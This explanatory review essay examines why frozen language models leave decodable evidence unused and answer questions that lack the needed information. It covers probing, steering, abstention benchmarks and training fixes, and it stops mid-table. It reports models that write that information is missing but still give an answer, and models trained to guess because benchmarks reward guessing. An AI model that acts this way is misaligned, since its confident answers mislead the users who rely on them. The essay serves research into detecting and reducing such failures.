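# Why frozen language models leave evidence unused and answer questions that lack the needed information

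## The two failures and the terms needed to describe them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and computes a score for every token that could come next. When it answers a question about a passage, it can fail in two ways that look similar from the outside, because both produce a fluent wrong answer. In the first, the passage contains the information needed and the model's internal state carries the right answer, but the model gives a different one. In the second, the passage lacks the information needed and the internal state carries some sign of this, but the model answers anyway. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses both failures with YOPO, a system that tries to answer better and to decline better in the same run.

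*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests models with prompts that begin with the line KEY1 = [apple], continue with a long stretch of filler, then give KEY2 = [banana], more filler, and the question "What is KEY1?" The answer is apple, but Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, got none of 400 such items right when the filler ran to 1,024 tokens. In this task the models mostly named a wrong candidate, often the more recent one, rather than refusing or producing garbage. This is an unused-evidence error, because the right value was often still available inside the model. With 256 tokens of filler, a simple classifier reading the model's final internal state recovered the correct word on 74 per cent of the items where the model had picked the wrong one, against about 2 per cent for guessing.

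If the first line is changed to KEY1 = [REDACTED] and the rest stays the same, nothing in the text determines the answer any more. The model should then abstain, which means telling the user that the question can't be answered from the text. A model that replies "banana" confabulates, which means it gives a definite answer that the available information does not support. Karim and colleagues use the redacted version to estimate how often a model would produce the right word without the evidence, and they note that such an obvious marker tends to push models towards abstaining. Ordinary text has no such marker. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the scores in ten models just before the first word of the reply. On average, the start of an answer still scored higher than the start of a phrase like "I don't know" on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions.

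### The residual stream

How a model gets from the prompt to the scores matters for both failures. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through one roughly as follows.

1. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands.
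2. The first layer reads these vectors, computes something from them, and adds its result back. It does not overwrite what was there. Part of the layer, the attention heads, moves information from one token's vector to another's, which is how "apple" at the top of a prompt can reach the question at the bottom. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately.
3. The next layer reads the sum and adds to it in turn, and so on up the stack. At any depth, the vector is the original embedding of the token plus everything the layers so far have added.
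4. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the vector at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary.

The running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. For the last step Nguyen and colleagues write

z_t = u_t · r_L + b_t

where r_L is the last hidden state, u_t is a fixed vector belonging to token t, b_t is a constant (often zero), and z_t is the score. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up.

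A toy example shows how a model's last hidden state can contain the right answer while the model writes the wrong one. Let the last hidden state be (1, 2, 5), the vector for "apple" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "banana" be (0, 1, 0). Apple scores 1 and banana scores 2, so the model writes "banana". Now suppose the third number is 5 whenever apple is right and −5 whenever banana is right. Apple is then the right answer here, and the third number is enough to tell which answer is right on every item, but neither word's score depends on it. Real models are messier, with far more numbers and much overlap between them. Still, Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that later layers will use it well.

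### Frozen models

A model's weights are the numbers that training has set. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. It may well have had extensive training already, including the kind that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Once it is frozen, any help has to come from reading or editing its hidden states while it runs.

One practical reason for keeping the model frozen is that the added parts can be small and easy to remove. The network that Luo and colleagues use to edit hidden states has 3.6 million trainable parameters, about 0.23 per cent of the model's 1.5 billion, and deleting it restores the original model. Freezing also ensures that whatever researchers find in the hidden states during an unedited run was already there. If they had retrained the model first, the retraining might have put the right answer there.

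The restriction also limits which models can be studied, because reading hidden states requires access to the weights. The studies therefore use open-weight models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest, used by Nguyen and colleagues, with about 35 billion. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of the leading commercial systems, so the evidence about those systems is behavioural.

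### Reading, scoring and changing a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property off hidden states. It changes nothing in the model. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use the most common kind, a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a probability: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88. If a probe beats chance on items it was not trained on, the property is decodable. (Luo and colleagues also use the word "probe", but for their editing network, which does change the model's behaviour. "MLP writer" is a less confusing name for that.)

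A direction is cheaper still, since nobody has to train it. Take hidden states from inputs that contain the needed information and from inputs that do not, average each group, and subtract:

d = mean(h | sufficient) − mean(h | insufficient)

The score of a new input is the dot product of its hidden state with d, scaled to length 1. Suppose the hidden states of sufficient inputs average (3, 1) and those of insufficient inputs average (1, 1). Then d is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0), and a new hidden state (2.6, 0.4) scores 2.6. The input counts as sufficient because its score is above 2, the threshold halfway between the groups. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign of the score, so a high score means "unanswerable".

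Steering means adding such a vector to the hidden state at some layer while the model runs, then letting the remaining layers continue from the altered value. In the toy example, adding (−2, 0) moves (2.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4), well into the insufficient side. If the model then abstains more often, something in the later layers responds to that direction. Even a highly accurate probe cannot establish this on its own.

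AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three sufficient inputs, the positive cases, score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two insufficient ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The sufficient input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

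Decision accuracy is the share of inputs that fall on the correct side of a chosen threshold. With the same five scores, accuracy is 0.8 (four of five correct) at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.6 (three of five) at a threshold of 0.45. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a good AUROC can accompany poor decisions if the threshold is badly placed.

Both measures allow a direct comparison between the information in a model's hidden states and the model's own answers. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, showed 15 models a stream of letters and had them mark each letter that matched the one two places back. The hard cases are lures, which match a letter one or three places back instead. The models' own preference for "match" separated true matches from lures with a median AUROC of 0.63, while a probe on the same models' hidden states reached 1.00 at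 its best layer. Luo and colleagues measured decision accuracy by asking Qwen2.5-7B directly whether a passage contained enough information. Its answers were correct in 71.3 per cent of cases on average over four question-answering datasets, while a direction read from the same run reached 82.5 per cent.

### Three ways for information to be missing

"The input does not contain enough information" covers several situations, and Kamiński and colleagues separate three.

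The passage may omit the answer. Lavi and colleagues give the example of a passage on English architecture that says the Norman style followed the Anglo-Saxon and preceded the Early Gothic. The question asks what came after Early Gothic, which the passage mentions without saying what followed it. SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, contains many questions of this kind. Researchers have also built unanswerable versions of questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one paragraph, by replacing a decisive paragraph with a similar one that lacks the answer.

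The question itself may omit a premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models abstain when they should, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but never mentions the dog's weight. The dose would be 25 mg for a 5 kg dog and 100 mg for a 20 kg dog, so a model that names a dose has assumed a weight it wasn't given. Mathematical word problems with a missing quantity also omit a premise.

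A question can also be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer. SelfAware, a dataset of such questions, includes "Did we invent math or discover it?" You can tell these questions from the other kinds because adding detail to the prompt would not settle them. A better passage would answer the architecture question, and the dog's weight would answer the owner's.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into six scenarios, which also include false premises, matters of taste and facts that have changed since training. They delete the set-up from arithmetic problems and classify the result as missing context, whereas Kamiński and colleagues would classify a missing quantity as a gap in the question. All of these cases call for the same behaviour from the model, but the shared label "unanswerable" doesn't establish that they leave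 the same trace in its hidden states.

### Neighbouring problems

Failing to recall a fact is a different problem, although it can sound like the first failure. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. No passage supplies the answer, Oasis, so the model has to recall it from its weights. The researchers count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it when given the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model also answers differently worded questions about it, in both directions. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without first writing out intermediate thoughts. This behavioural test does not show whether a stored fact reached a hidden state while the model processed the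 question. In the KEY1 example, by contrast, the evidence is in the prompt, and the classifier finds it in the hidden state on the same run that goes wrong.

"Reasoning" also needs care, because a model can be given a reasoning task without being a reasoning model. Luo and colleagues test their frozen models on a reasoning task called αNLI, in which the model reads two observations and picks the more plausible of two explanations, with no written working. Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A reasoning model usually means one that developers have trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek R1. Reasoning models can be frozen like any other. The extra training did not make models better at abstaining when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, both now old, with their ordinary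 counterparts. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. A model that writes out its working can also leave evidence unused. Karim and colleagues describe one that counts the r's in "strawberry" step by step and keeps the tally correctly, but after a long enough trace reports 6 instead of 3.

### What the evidence has to answer

Both failures first raise the question of whether the hidden state contains the information. A successful probe is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a classifier trained on labelled examples may compute part of the information itself. It may also detect a side effect of how researchers built the items, such as the trace left by a deleted sentence.

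If the information is there, the second question is why it does not determine the output. Nguyen and colleagues ask this about abstention, but it also applies to the example where the apple comes out as a banana. The later layers may never read the relevant part of the stream, as in the toy example with the third number, or they may read it but other contributions to the score outweigh it. A probe gives the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires intervening on the model while it runs.

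## What it means for evidence to be present but unused

A frozen model computes every hidden state from the prompt, using weights that are the same for all prompts. This limits what a hidden state can contain. Let X be the prompt, H a hidden state and Y the right answer. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer, averaged over many prompts. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

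I(H; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Layers can move, combine or discard the information in the prompt, but they can't add to it. When the KEY1 line reads [REDACTED], no hidden state contains the missing word, and as Luo and colleagues point out, no amount of reasoning can recover it. A related result, Fano's inequality, gives an upper bound on accuracy when information is missing.

The inequality is much less helpful for evidence that the prompt does contain. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who already knows which answers go with which prompts. That reader can work out the solution to a hard maths problem from its statement, and can tell whether any passage answers the question. In this sense the evidence, or the fact that it is missing, is "present" in every prompt, whatever the model does. A claim that evidence is present in a particular hidden state is meaningful only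 if it specifies a more limited reader who can extract it.

### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but the army can't use any of it. The paper defines a measure of information that depends on the reader, called predictive V-information.

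V is the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible answer. The reader must also be free to ignore the input. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any allowed predictor can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

V-information is the reduction in that uncertainty when the reader gets the input:

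I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ completely. For example, a hidden state might hold two numbers, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The right answer is "apple" if the signs match and "banana" if they don't.

| Hidden state | Right answer | Product of the two numbers |
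|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | apple | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | banana | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | banana | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | apple | +1 |

Without the hidden state, the best prediction gives each word probability 0.5, for a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per item. An unlimited reader compares the signs of the two numbers and is always right, so the hidden state carries 1 bit. A logistic regression can only use a weighted sum of the two numbers. Any weighting that lowers the loss on one row of the table raises it at least as much on another, so the best fit sets both weights to zero, and the V-information is 0.

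Suppose a layer now multiplies the two numbers and writes the product into the hidden state as a third number. The logistic regression can give the product a weight of 3, which assigns the right answer a probability of 0.953, for a log loss of 0.07 bits. The V-information is now at least 0.93 bits, and it approaches 1 as the weight grows. Shannon's measure stays at 1 bit because the multiplication adds no information, but the logistic regression can now use the information that was already there. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the situation before the multiplication in general terms, where a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

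A probe's performance on new items is in effect an estimate of V-information, where V is the set of classifiers the researcher allows. Xu and colleagues prove that these estimates become reliable with enough data if V is not too complex. A very flexible probe could overfit or do the multiplication itself.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, checked for this in models playing simple two-player games. They trained one linear predictor on the facts stated in the prompt (payoffs, past moves, the round number) and another on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. One target was the game's Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Another was which of two types of opponent the model was facing. On both, the predictor trained on the stated facts stayed at chance, while the one trained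 on the hidden states scored well above it. The model had therefore done part of the computation, as the multiplying layer did in the example. The two predictors performed much more similarly on the opponent's mix of moves, because that is little more than a count of past actions.

V-information is an average, so it can be positive even if the hidden state lowers the probability a reader gives the right answer on some items. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single items, which can be negative. If a reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without the hidden state and 0.2 with it, the value for that item is about -1.3 bits. The claim that a hidden state "contained the right answer" on a given item therefore rests on both the probe's performance over the whole dataset and its correct answer on that item.

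### Decodable evidence and used evidence

People who write that a model "knows" more than its answer shows may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test. The first is that the evidence is decodable from the hidden state, which a probe can establish. The second is that the model's computation uses the evidence, which researchers test by changing the evidence inside the hidden state (steering) and checking whether the output changes. The third is that using the evidence would change the answer, which is true if a decision based on the decoded evidence differs from the one the model made.

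The study of strategic play tests all three. Sobotka and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two actions, a variant of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the two-action games, the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds. A linear probe reads an estimate of that probability, which the researchers call an internal belief, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names its action. In four of the five inference tasks across the three games, such probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

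To test whether the estimate would improve play, they calculated the best response to it. Suppose action A earns 3 points if the opponent plays A and 8 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 6 and 2 in the same cases. If the opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time, B is better because it averages 4.8 points to A's 4.5. At 50 per cent, A is better, averaging 5.5 points to B's 4. Over 1,000 games with random payoffs, the best response to the decoded estimate beat the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2 per cent of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed. Llama's own play closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random choice and optimal play.

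The 95 per cent overstates how often a neglected belief was to blame. The main comparison uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the two actions, so a model that puts 0.9 on the better action still scores lower than a rule that always picks it. The researchers report that the conclusion also holds for the model's single most probable action. In addition, some of the games don't require a belief about the opponent. In one published example, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points depending on the opponent, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. With four payoffs drawn independently from the same range, half of all games have an action like this. Attention to the opponent would not correct a model's mistakes in those games.

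Steering gave weaker results than decoding. In around 70 per cent of trials in the two-action games, pushing the hidden states towards a different belief about the opponent moved play closer to what that belief would normally produce. Chance would give 50 per cent.

One can object that a weak steering effect doesn't show that the evidence is unused. The model's choice may depend on a richer representation spread over many directions, and the probe's direction may be only one component of it or a correlated by-product. Steering along that direction would then have little effect even if the model made full use of the evidence.

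Sobotka and colleagues reply that either way, the accurate estimate is available when the model decides. If the representation that governs action doesn't use that estimate, the model has failed to turn available information into a good action, and the mismatch between the two representations is one possible mechanism of that failure. They add that the payoff comparison involves no intervention, so it holds whatever the probe's direction does inside the model. The same shortfall appears when they use the beliefs that the models state in words, which they can read without a probe.

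This reply seems right that information in the hidden state would have supported better play. But it succeeds partly by definition, because the study counts an accurate estimate that a linear reader can extract as a belief, whether or not the model acts on it. It remains unclear whether the estimate ever entered the computation, and one of the study's own results suggests that it sometimes doesn't. In the hardest condition, where the model could identify the opponent's type only by working out equilibria from two payoff tables, the type was hardest to decode. Yet Llama chose the best response in 94 per cent of those games and Qwen3 in 86 per cent, more often than in the easiest condition. The researchers hypothesize that the models acted directly on the history and the payoffs without estimating the type. If a model can play well without the estimate that a probe is designed to detect, poor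 play doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to use that estimate.

The gap is also smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model released in March 2026, although the researchers could test only its stated beliefs. The best response to those beliefs improved expected payoffs in 8.5 per cent of two-action games and 28.1 per cent of three-action games.

### How decodable evidence can fail to reach the output

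The evidence may be at the wrong token position, because the model computes its scores for the next word from the last token position. In the KEY1 prompts, a probe at the word "apple" would easily decode "apple", but it would not show whether an attention head had copied that information to the last position. Sobotka and colleagues therefore read the last token.

Information may also become available too late for the model to use. If a result first appears in layer 70 of an 80-layer model, only ten layers remain to process it. If the question needs a further step, such as looking up the birthplace of a person the model has only just identified, the layers that perform such lookups may already have run.

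A third possibility is that the later layers don't read the direction in which the evidence lies, as in the earlier toy example where neither word's score depended on the third number. Sobotka and colleagues argue that the model's components can at least access linearly decodable information, because every component that reads the residual stream first applies a linear map to it. That is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but a probe's direction is fitted to labelled examples, while the maps in a frozen model are fixed. A linear probe may therefore decode evidence that none of the model's own maps reads.

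Later layers can also overwrite evidence. For example, a layer that adds (0, 0, −5) to the hidden state (1, 2, 5) sets the third number to zero. Or later layers may read the evidence correctly, but other influences outweigh it. This seems to happen in the two-action games. When the best response to the decoded belief was the action labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best response was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A, not the first option in the list.

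Probing the last position layer by layer can rule out some of these explanations. If overwriting were the cause, a probe would succeed in the middle layers and fail near the end. Sobotka and colleagues found that the facts about the opponent stayed decodable into the final layers. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30 of 80, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. Because the information reached the last position fairly early and remained there, an unread direction or a stronger competing influence is the more likely explanation in these games.

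### What the late layers do

When information reaches a token only in a late layer, its effect depends on what the remaining layers can do with it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on the tokens that came after, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the word the model was about to produce.

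They also applied the unembedding step to intermediate layers, which gives a provisional ranking of next words at each depth. From around the middle of the network, this ranking moved towards the final one. They interpret this to mean that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half uses what is already in the residual stream to adjust the probabilities of the current word.

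The researchers found no sign that models rely more on deeper layers for harder problems. They computed an average depth, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, for maths problems at several levels of difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts. The average did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

Whether a model uses evidence may depend more on when that evidence forms than the number of remaining layers suggests. Evidence that reaches the last position in the second half of the layers can still shift the score of the next word, but it is unlikely to feed another step of inference. Evidence that forms late at an earlier position will have little effect on later tokens. Through much of the first half, each layer's contribution points partly against the vector already in the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret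 as erasure. In the second half, the contributions mostly point in the same direction as that vector. Evidence is therefore more likely to be overwritten early than late, which is consistent with the decoded beliefs surviving in the games.

These findings describe a tendency, and the evidence is fairly thin. Most of the main results come from ten school-level maths problems, with supporting analyses on other Llama and Qwen models. The measure of erasing can't identify which information a layer removes. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture doesn't force the pattern.

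### The incentive to guess

The best-known explanation of confabulation doesn't refer to hidden states at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because developers optimise them for tests on which guessing pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

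p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining earns 0, so answering scores better on average whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 attempts, which still scores higher than always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but they note that under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

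They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that contradicts their formula and would put the break-even point at two thirds.) On the redacted KEY1 prompt, where a guess has about a 2 per cent chance of being right, guessing has an expected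 score of 0.02 points under right-or-wrong grading and −2.92 points with the penalty.

Tests can shape a model only through its training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one route, in which developers train models against a reward model that has learned from human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents both the incentive account and a more pessimistic one, based on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. This proof is less relevant to abstention than it sounds. Kalai and colleagues observe that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

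The incentive account explains why training would favour an answer over an abstention. If "I don't know" never scores points, training doesn't reward a model for connecting a signal of missing information to those words. But the account doesn't explain why a model whose hidden state encodes that a passage is insufficient fails to report this when asked. When Luo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the passage was sufficient, its replies were less accurate than the direction read from its hidden state in the same run. "Not enough" was an ordinary answer to this question, correct on exactly half the items, and falsely claiming that the passage was sufficient gained nothing. A general habit of answering might carry over to this question, but that would be a further claim about how the model works, which the incentive account doesn't establish.

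The account also leaves open where the signal gets lost. This matters because the proposed remedy, stating a threshold in the prompt, can help a frozen model only if its computation links its uncertainty to whether it answers or abstains. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

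## How models behave when a question lacks information

Researchers can rarely be sure which facts a model has learned, but they can control what a prompt contains. Most tests of abstention therefore take an answerable question and remove information needed to answer it. The method of removal affects what a model's score means.

### Building questions that have no answer

For SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, people read a paragraph and wrote questions that it doesn't answer, although it contains something that looks like an answer. If writers often add "not" or swap a word for its opposite when they do this, a classifier can pick out the unanswerable questions from their wording alone, without the passage.

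Another method deletes a premise from a maths problem with a known solution. Kirichenko and colleagues did this crudely for three sets of maths and science questions, using a text-matching rule that cut everything before the final question. The remaining prompt may be as short as "How many slices are left?", so its length alone shows that information is missing.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses QuestBench, a test set that removes only one variable from each school-level problem, which makes the missing information much harder to spot. In a similar example from *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the question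 is how many slices remain. The answer depends on how many slices the pizza had, which the problem doesn't state. A pizza of 12 slices would leave 3, and one of 24 would leave 8.

The original versions of such problems are usually public, so a model trained on the complete version may recall the missing number. Recalling the number is a different mistake from inventing one, but the test counts both as failures to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been trained on some of the benchmark data.

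Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, choose more carefully which premise to damage. They use a language model to split a problem into its conditions and graph the steps from those conditions to the answer. The model then picks a condition on that path, removes it or makes it vague, and rewrites the problem to read naturally. In one original problem, a contestant gains 5 points for each correct answer and loses 2 for each wrong one, attempts all ten problems and scores 29, which means seven correct answers. The altered version mentions only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, so nine correct answers at 4 points each and one wrong answer at minus 7 would also give 29.

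In the training data, a language model has rewritten the unanswerable problems, which hides that information is missing, but the answerable problems keep their original wording. A model that trains on both could learn to tell them apart by style.

The unanswerable versions of MuSiQue questions change only a supporting paragraph, so the question's wording doesn't indicate whether it can be answered. The passage still can, because it may share fewer names with the question once the decisive paragraph is gone. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and the datasets differ in format and in the share of questions that lack an answer. Anything trained on the pooled labels can therefore do well by recognising which dataset a question came from.

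These clues are most useful to systems that learn from the labels, such as fine-tuned models and probes. A frozen model that only answers the questions has no access to the labels, so an obvious gap only makes the test easier for it.

### Counting answers and abstentions

Accuracy on answerable questions cannot reveal whether a model abstains when it should. Suppose two models each receive 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, with these invented results:

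| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 90 | 86 |
| Answerable, wrong | 10 | 8 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 6 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 95 | 20 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 5 | 80 |

On a standard benchmark, which contains only answerable questions, model A scores 90 per cent and model B scores 86 per cent. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, is 5 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. Answer-or-abstain accuracy counts both correct answers to answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, A scores 47.5 per cent (95 of 200) and B scores 83 per cent (166 of 200).

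Recall can also mislead, because a model that always abstains would score 100 per cent. Researchers therefore also report abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Model B's precision is 80 out of 86, or 93 per cent. Its over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, is 6 per cent.

All these counts depend on the definition of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a direct answer, such as a request for clarification or a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. Another language model classifies the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88 per cent of a sample.

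Gu and colleagues add measures for models that write out their reasoning. The detection rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model writes, at any point, that information is missing. The overall abstention rate is the same as abstention recall. Abstention-at-detection is the share of detected cases that end in an abstention:

A@D = (questions detected and abstained on) / (questions detected)

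Suppose model A noted the missing information on 45 of its 100 unanswerable questions, including the five where it abstained. Its abstention-at-detection is 5/45, or 11 per cent. If it had noted the gap only on those five, its overall abstention rate would still be 5 per cent, but its abstention-at-detection would be 100 per cent. The main problem would then be failing to notice gaps, rather than failing to act on the gaps it had noted, as in the first case.

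### Missing context and missing knowledge

AbstentionBench covers questions whose context is incomplete and questions that nobody can answer. Most models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained reliably only when the answer was unknown to everyone. Abstention recall was close to perfect on a set of questions about matters such as future events and unsolved problems, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had deleted the patient's details.

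One plausible explanation is that a model can often recognize a question nobody can answer from its topic. A question about next year's election winner looks unanswerable whatever else the prompt contains. But to notice that a patient's age is missing, a model has to work out what the diagnosis requires and check whether the prompt provides it.

A model may also lack a fact that other people know, such as the birthday for which DeepSeek-V3 made up a date. AbstentionBench comes closest to testing this with questions whose answers have changed. It compares the October and December 2024 versions of a current-affairs dataset and counts a question as unanswerable if its answer differs between them. A model that answers such a question is relying on outdated knowledge, which is a different failure from overlooking missing information in the prompt.

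The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but two comparisons between related models are still informative. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to average abstention. The second comparison is between versions of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example conversations improved abstention in most scenarios but sharply reduced it when context was missing. The researchers suspect that the conversations included few questions with missing context. A later stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered abstention again, as the incentive account of guessing would predict.

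### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The detection-to-abstention study by Gu and colleagues covers only missing context. They tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, both open reasoning models, on maths problems with deleted premises and on incomplete questions about history, maths, science and medicine.

DeepSeek wrote that information was missing but answered anyway on about 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3 did so on about 32 per cent. These figures are the difference between how often each model wrote that information was missing (45.3 per cent for DeepSeek and 52.9 per cent for Qwen3) and how often it abstained (18.6 and 21.1 per cent). The subtraction assumes that a model always mentions the missing information when it abstains. The researchers make this assumption because all 200 abstentions in an audit mentioned the missing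 condition.

More often, the models gave no written sign of noticing that information was missing. This happened on 55 per cent of the questions for the DeepSeek model and 47 per cent for Qwen3. Of the replies that answered an unanswerable question, about a third of DeepSeek's and two fifths of Qwen3's had mentioned the problem.

The detection figures come from another language model that judged the responses, and its instructions stated that the question lacked necessary information. This could make it more likely to count a vague remark as detection, although it agreed with human annotators on about 96 per cent of 300 responses. The detection rate also covers only what a model writes, and its hidden states may contain a signal that information is missing even when its text doesn't mention it.

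### Judge-Then-Solve

To close the gap, Gu and colleagues train models to decide whether a question has an answer before they try to solve it. They call the method Judge-Then-Solve. The model's reasoning has to follow a fixed format:

1. The model lists what the question provides and what it asks for.
2. It checks whether anything needed for a unique answer is missing.
3. It writes a one-word verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable".
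4. After "unanswerable" it must stop reasoning at once and explain what is missing. After "answerable" it solves the problem as usual.

On the pizza problem, the model lists the two fractions and the two slices, writes that the problem doesn't relate slices to fractions of the pizza, and stops.

Training starts with 1,091 examples of the format, which GPT-5.2 wrote. Reinforcement learning follows, with eight responses to each question. Training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A response earns 1 point for following the format and 1 point if its final reply matches its verdict. If it meets both conditions, it gains another point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, and loses a point for abstaining on an answerable question. The main combinations add up as follows:

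| Question | Verdict | Final reply | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
| Unanswerable | Answerable | Gives an answer | 2 |
| Unanswerable | Unanswerable | Gives an answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Answerable | Correct answer | 3 |
| Answerable | Answerable | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Answerable | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |

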